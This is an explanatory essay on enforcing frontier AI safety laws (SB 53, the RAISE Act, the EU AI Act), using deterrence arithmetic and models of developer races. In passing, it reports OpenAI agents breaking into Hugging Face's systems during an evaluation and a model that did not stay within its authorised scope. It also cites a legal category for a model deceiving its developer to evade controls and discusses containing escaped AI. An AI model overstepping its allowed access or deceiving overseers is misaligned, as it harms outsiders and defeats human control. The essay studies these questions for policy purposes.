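# Enforcing AI safety rules when breaking them is more profitable

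## What the enforcement problem is and why aligned AI does not remove it

An AI safety rule is a legal duty meant to limit the harm an AI system can do. It may require a company to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, protect the model from theft, or report serious incidents to a regulator. A government enforces such rules by inspecting companies, fining them, taking them to court, or cutting off the equipment they would need to break the rules.

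The newest of these rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, though each law sets its own threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

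These laws share an enforcement problem with tax law and pollution law. A company that earns more by breaking a rule than by keeping it has a reason to break it, and once it does, its competitors have a reason to follow. Learning to build safe AI would not remove this problem, because a company might still earn more by building the unsafe kind.

### From a safe system to safe conduct

An AI system is aligned when it reliably tries to do what its developers or users intend. Alignment can fail because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. A system may therefore learn a goal that resembles the intended one during training but departs from it later. Nobody has solved this problem, and Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that people who dismiss the danger cannot produce a method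 for demonstrably controlling even current general-purpose systems.

If a laboratory published a reliable method for aligning AI tomorrow, every developer in the world could build an aligned system, but there are reasons to expect that some would not.

A system built with the method would probably take more money or time to develop than an unsafe one, or be less capable. Researchers call this difference the alignment tax. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, divides the possible responses into getting developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate, and reducing the tax by improving the methods.

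Opinions on the size of this tax vary widely. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described an "easy" view on which preventing catastrophe takes perhaps 1–10% of the resources needed to develop the system, and a "medium" view on which it takes 10–100%, measured in money, time or whatever fits best. These figures describe what people in the field seemed to believe in 2018 and are not measurements. Dafoe's more lasting point is that the size of the tax matters only in combination with the value of being slightly ahead. A developer can give up some performance for safety if a slightly better model earns only slightly more, but even a small sacrifice is damaging if the best model takes most of the market.

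Much of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on people who had no part in building it. Economists call this a negative externality, and factory smoke is the textbook case. Dafoe applied the term to the catastrophic risks of advanced AI and argued that these externalities are especially hard to manage because they may be extreme in size, are difficult to predict, and cross borders and generations. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so its shareholders have no financial reason to pay to prevent damage beyond that amount.

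Competition worsens the problem because a rival that skips safety work can release its model earlier or charge less for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*, he argued that when several projects are close to building advanced AI and the first will benefit substantially, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning.

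A developer that would rather be careful has poor options in such a race. Carlsmith, who works at the frontier developer Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes them in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A company with a lead can use it to do safety work, but only until its competitors catch up. A company without one can drop out and publish safety research for everyone to use, but the companies still racing go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

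Carlsmith thinks people tend to overstate how perverse the incentives are. The usual comparison is with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. But if a catastrophe would be bad enough, an actor may prefer to go slowly provided its rivals do too, which is closer to what game theorists call a stag hunt. Enforcement would then be easier, because a law that visibly binds its rivals would give a cautious company the assurance it needs, and fear of the penalty would matter less. Carlsmith accepts, however, that an actor who does not believe in the risk may rush ahead even with that assurance.

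The post *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* takes this reasoning as far as it will go. Its author argues that a safe AI is beside the point unless something prevents everybody else from building a dangerous one, and names three things that might:

- An aligned system could perform a "pivotal act", a term from the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for one drastic step that ends the danger. His toy example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI.
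- Governments could restrict access to hardware or data, for all actors and for as long as necessary.
- Defence could turn out to be easier than attack, so that aligned systems hold off unaligned ones indefinitely.

A cheap and reliable alignment method would shrink the alignment tax, so fewer developers would gain by skipping alignment. One author, who bets on government restriction, therefore goes too far in claiming that alignment without a pivotal act would not reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction. Some developers would still gain by skipping alignment, however, and their number could grow. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that solving alignment without stopping further developers would likely lead to more and more systems that can improve themselves, each aligned to the intentions of particular people.

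### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker supplied the standard account of when a rule holds. In "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach" (1968), Becker treated the offender as someone who weighs what an offence brings in against what it is likely to cost. In the simplest version, breaking a rule does not pay if

p × F > g

where p is the chance that the violator ends up paying a penalty, F is the size of that penalty, and g is what the violator gains.

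Suppose a safety test would delay a new model by a month and cost its developer $60 million in lost sales and staff time. Without the test, there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage to outsiders, an expected harm of $100 million. The developer's own expected loss from such an accident is $10 million. Society should want the test because it costs $60 million and averts $110 million of expected harm. But the developer counts only its own gains and losses. Skipping the test saves it $60 million but adds $10 million in expected losses, so g is $50 million.

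Suppose a law now requires the test. If the developer believes it has a 10% chance of being fined $300 million, the expected penalty is $30 million, and skipping the test is still more profitable. Doubling either the fine or the chance of getting caught raises the expected penalty to $60 million, which is enough to make compliance cheaper. Becker noted that raising the fine costs the state less, because catching more offenders takes investigators, while a larger fine costs little more to impose than a small one.

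Christiano's two responses fit into the same inequality. Better alignment methods lower g, while enforcement raises p × F. The two can partly substitute for each other, and a safety method that costs almost nothing needs only light enforcement.

The arithmetic generously assumes that the developer has a realistic idea of p and can pay F. A small company that could cause a $10 billion accident cannot pay for one, so lawyers call it judgment-proof. In the worst cases that worry AI safety researchers, there may be no functioning court left to collect anything. For harms on that scale, an enforcer has to penalise the developer for skipping the test, because a penalty after the disaster would come too late.

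### Could aligned systems contain the unsafe ones?

Aligned AI could perhaps do much of the enforcer's work. If the leading developers hold the strongest models and those models are aligned, the models could find and repair software weaknesses before an attacker reaches them, watch for signs of a dangerous system at large, and help to shut it down. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) lists threat detection, risk assessment and automated security operations among the things AI can improve for a defender, but stresses that AI can also help attackers. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) observes that a lawful defender may also have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. It adds that a decisive advantage for defence might reduce the need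 for measures that are hard to coordinate, such as an international pause.

This is the most serious reply to the case for enforcement, and a good deal has to go right for it to work.

Defensive AI systems have to be strong enough to stop an attacker. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that a defensive system needs at least every capability that an attacking system would need to pose an existential threat, so with the same resources it would have to be able to do the same damage. If that is right, a system that is safe because its developer kept it weak is of little use for defense. Where making a system safe also reduces its performance (the "alignment tax"), a careful developer starts behind a rival that skipped the safety work, unless the careful developer already had a lead, and leads are hard to keep in a close race.

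It is also unclear whether defence is easier than attack. Dafoe calls a technology defence-biased when attacking takes more resources than defending, for a given goal, and he leaves open which side AI favours. He reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, conjectured that AI would favour defence in cyberspace. He also cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in whose view narrow defensive systems would beat general ones because they specialise. Dafoe remarks that narrow offensive systems should beat general ones too, by the same logic.

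otto.barten and Martin see several disadvantages for the defender. It has to secure many weak points, and the attacker needs only one of them. Layers of imperfect protection can make up for this, unless success in a single domain is enough to win outright, for instance by gaining control of a weapon of mass destruction. The defender must also obey the law, while an attacking system can spread to any server it manages to hack and pay people with stolen money. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust even well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with broadly human-level ability) enough to let them mount a defence. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem.

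All of these arguments rely on analogy and thought experiment, as otto.barten and Martin admit is true of the field in general. They wrote their text partly with AI assistance. One reader complained that much of it read as machine-written, and another found it long and vague for the ideas it contains. They conclude that the balance remains uncertain, which seems right, so a government that relied on containment would be taking a large risk on an unsettled question.

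Somebody also has to build the defences and get hospitals, banks and power companies to install them before the unsafe system arrives. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops, one in which AI labour speeds up the growth of capabilities and one in which it speeds up safety work, and the safety loop has to outpace or restrain the other. In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's post, Seth Herd expects the kind of defences it discusses to help against AGI but hardly against systems that strategise at a truly superhuman level. He estimates that the defences would gain months to years.

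The difficulty most relevant to enforcement is legal. Even if the technology works and a leading developer's system detects a dangerous model running on another company's computers, the developer has no right to break in and delete it. otto.barten and Martin consider who might act. A private security firm can protect its clients' systems but has few legal options outside them. Police can act only on their own territory and only after someone has broken a law. An army or a secret service can reach further but might start a war. So if no law forbids the dangerous model and its owner does not agree to shut it down, a defender that respects the law may be unable to stop it.

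A similar exchange took place under *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*. A commenter objected that even one aligned AGI would make the world a lot safer, since it could help detect and prevent others that seek power. The author replied that only a state could legally force people not to build AI, and only with regulation in place. The author has the stronger argument, because aligned systems could greatly help a regulator enforce a rule, but someone would have to pass the rule first.

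Another reply is that even if containment may fail, the gain from cheating is small. Dafoe describes people who think incentives are already sound, because companies do not want to build bridges that fall down or nuclear plants that melt down. Others expect incentives to become sound after a few accidents have led to consumer pressure, lawsuits and new regulation. If safety costs little, or if customers will pay extra for it, then g is small or even negative, and modest enforcement will be enough. The next section examines the evidence for that. The bridge comparison is limited, though, because a collapsed bridge ruins its builder's business, whereas some AI harms could fall on people who never bought anything from the developer.

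### Three kinds of violator

A penalty that stops one sort of offender may be useless against another, so it matters who is likely to break the rules and how.

The first case is a regulated firm that cuts corners. It accepts that the law applies to it but quietly does less than required, for example by shortening a test or leaving an awkward result out of a report. Volkswagen, which Dafoe cites as a firm that actively deceived its regulators, fitted diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests. Such a firm has offices, bank accounts, customers, and employees who may talk. Inspections and whistleblower protection raise p, larger fines raise F, and both should affect what the firm does.

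A firm that restructures to escape the rules may break no law. It can train a model just below the legal threshold, divide the work among affiliates, or move it to a country with weaker requirements, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Since the firm has committed no violation, p is zero, and raising F does not increase the expected penalty. Legislators can address this by drafting the law to count affiliated companies together, or to cover any model sold in their market, wherever the developer trained it. Agreements between countries would also help. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about regulation inside one country but expects its effect to be limited while some other country is less restrained.

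Some builders may ignore the law because they are beyond the reach of any court that would punish them, have nothing to seize, or want something other than money. otto.barten and Martin discuss owners who would want their AI to take over because they believe it could run the world better, and owners who do not consider their system a threat. Fines would do little to deter either group. Carlsmith notes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run models, and that this compute comes from a very specific supply chain. Governments can therefore withhold compute even from builders they could never bring to court.

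A company can also move from one of these groups to another. A fine large enough to stop it from cutting corners also makes restructuring more attractive, because escaping the fine saves the company more. A regulator that raises penalties but leaves gaps in the law may record fewer violations without any improvement in safety.

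## Estimating what a developer gains by breaking the rules

In the previous section's example, a developer gained $50 million by skipping a safety test. Real companies do not publish such a figure, so an enforcer has to estimate it. The easier part of the gain g to estimate is the staff time and computing power saved. The harder part, which depends on the market, is the value to the company of an earlier release, minus the business it would lose if customers left after an accident.

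### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the market part of this gain. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

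A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so a rival's success is as good as its own at e = 0 and as bad as a disaster at e = 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n when there are n teams. Gain and cost balance at

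s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. In the latter case the most capable team always wins, but how safely it does so depends on its lead. If it leads by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e (at most 1), which is just low enough that the runner-up does not find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and catch up. A close race is therefore a dangerous one. With µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

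| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams increases the danger here, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. In that case extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is then unlikely to win.

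Ignorance is the safest state in every row, which is awkward for a regulator that wants companies to publish what their models can do. But knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that push a technology forward while the risk of a disaster that would destroy both rises or stays the same. Either firm can stop for good and keep earning from what it has already built. While the risk is low compared with the profit from continuing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other stops.

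If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at a limited level of technology. If firms find out only after a very long delay, neither may ever stop, and disaster becomes certain. Even a moderate delay tempts each firm to keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped. The gain from continuing therefore depends partly on what a company can find out about its competitors' conduct, and an enforcer can change that.

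### Racing for a prize with negative value

The danger of a global catastrophe may not make a company careful, even though its owners and staff would suffer too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, they put more of it into speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical market size, the firms still race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

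Dziuda explains this in a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. If other firms are racing, a catastrophe will hit a company whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win.

As an invented example, suppose a company values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000, and whoever builds AGI has a 20% chance of causing one. AGI is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120 to the winner, so the company would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival will build it anyway, staying out is worth −200, because the company still faces the 20% risk and has no chance of winning. Joining with an even chance of winning is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 − 200 = −160, which is better by 40, as long as the company's entry does not raise the risk much.

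An enforcer that deducts the full damage of a catastrophe from g would make a serious mistake, because the company counts only the danger that its own conduct adds and only its own share of the damage. *The Suicide Region* (2025), a paper on the timing of the race, similarly argues that the race stops only if each firm must itself bear the losses from ruin. It also derives the private liability at which waiting becomes worthwhile again.

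Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make development safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk in such a market, though it would reduce the risk in a crowded one.

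Economists disagree about whether more competitors make the race more reckless. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached a different result from the paper on AGI that Polborn co-wrote a year later. In the earlier model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Adding a second player creates the danger, but adding more players reduces the recklessness. Whether a given level of activity can last depends only on the most reckless player. Because the models differ this much, an enforcer has little reason to use the number of companies in a market to measure how much each one gains by cheating.

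### The price of a month's delay

None of these models puts g in dollars. For a fast-growing company, the revenue lost to a delay gives a rough idea.

Suppose a safety test holds up a company's growth for a time d. The company stays at its initial revenue for that long and then grows exactly as it would have done, only later. Over the whole period, it has gained an extra stretch d at the initial rate and lost a stretch d at nearly the final rate. The revenue it gives up is about

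d × (final run rate − initial run rate)

where the run rate is current revenue scaled up to a full year.

Anthropic put its annual revenue run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and at over $47 billion in May 2026. A one-month delay at the start would have cost it about one twelfth of the $38 billion increase, or $3.2 billion, over those five months. This slightly overstates the loss because it counts the whole last month at the final rate. If revenue grew by a steady percentage each month, the loss is about $2.6 billion.

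Even the lower figure probably overstates what Anthropic would have gained by skipping a month of tests. It counts revenue, some of which goes to pay for the computers that serve customers. Some of the company's growth also doesn't depend on the new release, because people keep signing up for existing models while the next one is in testing, and some customers wait for it. If the company kept 40 cents of each extra dollar, and a third of the growth depended on the delayed model, the $3.2 billion would shrink to about $430 million, which is still more than eight times the gain in the earlier example. Both fractions are guesses, and an enforcer would need the company's internal accounts and sales forecasts to replace them.

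The true gain could also be larger than this, because the calculation assumes that the company returns to the same growth curve. A rival might use the month to win its customers for good, depending on how close the rival is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developer halted. With that lead, a company that lost a month would lose some sales but stay in first place. If its competitor were only two weeks behind, it could lose first place too.

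A second paper by the same economist, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attempts to put a number on this competition for first place. Three laboratories pass through a dangerous period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. At the end each holds a business of some value, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. Arriving a month earlier benefits a laboratory in two ways:

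- It receives everything a month sooner, which is worth 0.25% at the discount rate Gan assumes.
- It improves its odds of winning the prize. In the model, each month of head start raises a laboratory's odds against a given rival by about 7.5%. Two thirds of the winning chances belong to its two rivals, and the prize makes up half of the total value at stake. The improvement is therefore worth 7.5% × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2.5%.

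A laboratory that expects to end up with, say, $500 billion would gain 2.75% of that, or almost $14 billion, for every month it saves. If all three laboratories took a month longer, their odds would not change and each would lose only 0.25%, or $1.25 billion. A safety rule therefore costs each laboratory relatively little if everyone keeps it, but a penalty has to outweigh the larger sum a laboratory would gain by breaking the rule alone.

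These percentages are much less reliable than they look, because Gan chose the value of a head start to make the laboratories in the model race at a speed taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, rather than measuring it in any market. In that scenario, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability to 6%.

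One of Gan's results matters for the design of rules even if the numbers are wrong. When every laboratory must devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%, because the laboratories also race faster. They put the remaining 75% into research and leave nothing for customers. No real company could afford to do this, but the model leaves out revenue along the way. The delay calculation includes those sales but leaves out the prize. The two figures therefore measure different parts of g, and an enforcer would have to consider both. Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so each company would gain as much as before by going faster.

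### When the market rewards safety

A developer gains less by skimping on safety if its customers will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a supply chain in which one company provides a language model to several competing businesses. These could be travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined. Both the agencies and the provider can pay for additional safety training.

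In this model, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from the others. The provider may spend too little. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $6 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. The industry would gain $4 million, but if the provider can recover only half of the savings through its fees, it receives $5 million and does not do the training.

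The new laws regulate frontier developers, which are in the provider's position, so the encouraging half of the result mostly applies to other firms. Even among the agencies, fiercer competition can reduce total spending on safety because it leaves them less profit to invest. Tsoy also analyzes only everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks.

Reputation could discipline developers more directly. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) simulates developers who choose whether to make a safe product and users who choose whether to adopt it. Users can pay to follow a careful news outlet that correctly identifies a developer with probability q, or follow a careless one that makes random recommendations.

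Call the developer's benefit from an adopted product b and the extra cost of making it safe c. If all users follow the careful outlet, a safe developer earns q × b − c on average and an unsafe one earns (1 − q) × b. Safety pays if

c < (2q − 1) × b

With b = 0.4, safety is worth up to 0.32 if the outlet is right 90% of the time, and nothing if it guesses. In the simulations, where not everyone relied on the careful outlet, safe development tended to break down at a lower cost, around 0.25.

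Once most products in this model are safe, users stop paying for information and adopt everything, which makes unsafe products profitable again until the careful outlets regain their audience. The population ended up with no safe products and no users from 38.6% of the starting points that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried. The model includes harm to a product's users, who have an obvious reason to stop using it, but not harm to anyone else.

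*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for frontier AI. It predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable investment in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. For catastrophic risks, it cites signs of neglect, including a growing number of reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. A frontier safety law is likely to require such tests, so market incentives may be weakest for the rules where the enforcer most needs their help.

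Some economists see a wider role for market forces. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that companies competing to sell the best coding assistant may make AI easier to control as a by-product. They also cite work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole on firms that care about morality as well as profit. Stiff competition makes it harder for such a firm to sell a safer, slightly worse product, but it also lowers the profits at stake, so behaving well costs the firm less. Bryan and Teodoridis think the net effect in AI is unclear, but they agree that without liability for harm, companies will race to market regardless of the safety risk.

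Being first is not always an advantage either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies sometimes hold back to learn from their rivals' early releases. A company in that position gains nothing by skipping a test that would delay its release. But where the first mover has an advantage, companies release too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more similar.

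### Voluntary pauses and a withdrawn pledge

Companies sometimes held back in 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model, in October. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks in August, Axios reported at the time.

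These decisions probably cost OpenAI money, and they count against the view that a developer will always choose speed. They are weaker evidence that a developer would accept a loss to protect outsiders. Few customers want a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's agents had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits and lost sales, so g may well have been negative for this release. The earlier GPT-6 Astra also remained available, which made the delay cheaper. A harder test would be whether a developer delays a model that customers like and that endangers only other people, when a rival is about to overtake it.

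Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

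A month earlier, at the World Economic Forum, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined in. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said much the same. Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei as adding that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

Anthropic's argument is reasonable up to a point. In Gan's model, too, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, and rivals may even speed up in response if the prize is small compared with the rest of their business. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly leads its competitors to slow down as well. Anthropic's pledge was hardly a credible commitment, since the company could withdraw it by publishing a new version of its policy.

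The argument also suited Anthropic financially. Its run rate grew fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, so a pause would have cost more every month. An outsider cannot tell how much this influenced the decision. It makes little difference to an enforcer, because a company has the same reason to skip a test whether it sincerely believes it must keep up or merely wants the revenue.

The new policy makes restraint depend on being ahead, and some evidence suggests that people generally behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on pairs of participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a private risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose it more often when they had fallen behind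 or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their general attitude to risk mattered less. This pattern comes from exploratory analyses, and company boards may behave differently from people in an experiment. Still, it suggests that an enforcer with few inspectors should watch the companies that are falling behind at least as closely as the leader, even though the leader has more revenue at stake.

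## Choosing whom the rules bind and what they require

The wording of a safety law determines which companies it binds and how much they would save by breaking it. The way a legislature writes the law can therefore make enforcement much easier or nearly impossible.

### Model, company or use

A rule about models covers any system above a technical threshold, usually an amount of training compute. Developers can work out in advance whether a model will cross it, but the threshold becomes outdated as they learn to get the same abilities from less compute. A rule about companies covers those above a minimum revenue or size. This spares small firms the paperwork, but a small firm with rich investors can build a dangerous model before it has sold anything. A rule about uses covers, for example, everyone who screens job applicants with AI, whoever made the model. It suits harms that depend on the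 setting, such as discrimination in hiring. It does little about a model that escapes its developer's control before anyone uses it.

Legislators also have to decide when in a model's life a rule applies. A duty that applies before training can stop a dangerous model from being built, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. A duty that applies before release can rely on tests of the model, but by then the developer has spent the money and wants to earn it back. Liability after the harm requires no forecasts, but it comes too late if the harm is a catastrophe, and it has little effect on a company that can't pay the damages.

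What the law requires matters most to the enforcer. If it requires disclosure, an inspector only has to check that a document exists and is true. If it requires a procedure, such as a particular test, a company can go through the steps carelessly. If it requires a result, such as never releasing a model that helps people build biological weapons, it comes closest to what the public cares about, but somebody has to be able to measure that result.

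### The frontier laws compared

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set one threshold for models and another for companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenues, including those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the legal database AGORA, reproduces the enacted text containing these definitions. The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, repeats them almost word for word.

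Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned New York's RAISE Act more closely with California law. She had signed the original act in December 2025 but objected that its duties lacked "adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the agreed amendments replaced a compute test for large developers with a revenue test, so the heavier duties now bind fewer companies. The amendments also removed a ban on large developers deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

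Illinois legislators have also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315. Each state that writes its own definitions gives developers another set to comply with, and those definitions may have new gaps.

The European AI Act applies to providers regardless of revenue. It places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and adds heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

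| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 for the heavier duties |
| Company threshold | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | None |
| All covered developers | Publish a basic report with each new model; report critical incidents; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same | Keep technical documentation; inform downstream companies; adopt a copyright policy; summarise training data |
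| Heavier duties | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments, including for internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred; the same 24-hour rule | Without undue delay |
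| Research exemptions | No general one; access for evaluation does not count as deployment | The same, plus academic research at New York universities and the Empire AI consortium | Models made solely for scientific research and development |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |

The state laws mostly require disclosure. The AI Act goes further by requiring providers to mitigate systemic risks, regardless of what they have promised in their own documents. However, much of what "mitigate" means is left to the AI Office and the courts.

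A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a disclosure statement. The statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It helps the regulator know whom to call, but it is not a safety licence, because a company with a reckless safety programme could fill it in as easily as any other.

Definitions can also undo a duty that looks strict. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute contrasts this with recent assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events.

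SB 53 shows the difficulty. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
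- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injures nobody and does a few million dollars of damage could probably qualify only under the fourth category, and only if the agents deceived OpenAI itself. The RAISE Act uses the same four categories, so its shorter deadline would not apply to an incident outside them.

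### Ways around the definitions

A company planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations can avoid both state laws by cutting the run by 5%, probably with little loss of capability. This mainly tempts companies near the threshold, since one that needs several times as much compute to keep up with its rivals would fall behind if it cut that far. The AI Act's rules are harder to avoid this way because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations.

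Both states expect their definitions to become outdated. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance if the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour simple numerical thresholds, which are also the easiest for developers to stay just below.

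Splitting a company to stay under the revenue threshold is harder than splitting it to stay under the compute threshold, because the law adds up the revenues of all affiliates (companies that control one another or share an owner) but does not add up their compute in the same way. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 0.6 × 10^26 operations and its sister company continues the training with another 0.6 × 10^26. The finished model is over the compute threshold, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, and each subsidiary can argue that it used too little. A court might reject that argument. New York's drafters made it easier to reject by defining "person" to include a group acting in concert, while the definitions in California's act do not cover the word.

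The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that passes $500 million in March doesn't take on the heavier duties until the following January, when it may already have released several more models. A laboratory funded by investors may develop its most dangerous system before it reaches the threshold. It would still have to report critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. In New York, the civil penalty for failing to publish or report applies only to large developers, so F may be zero for a smaller developer under that provision, even where the duty exists.

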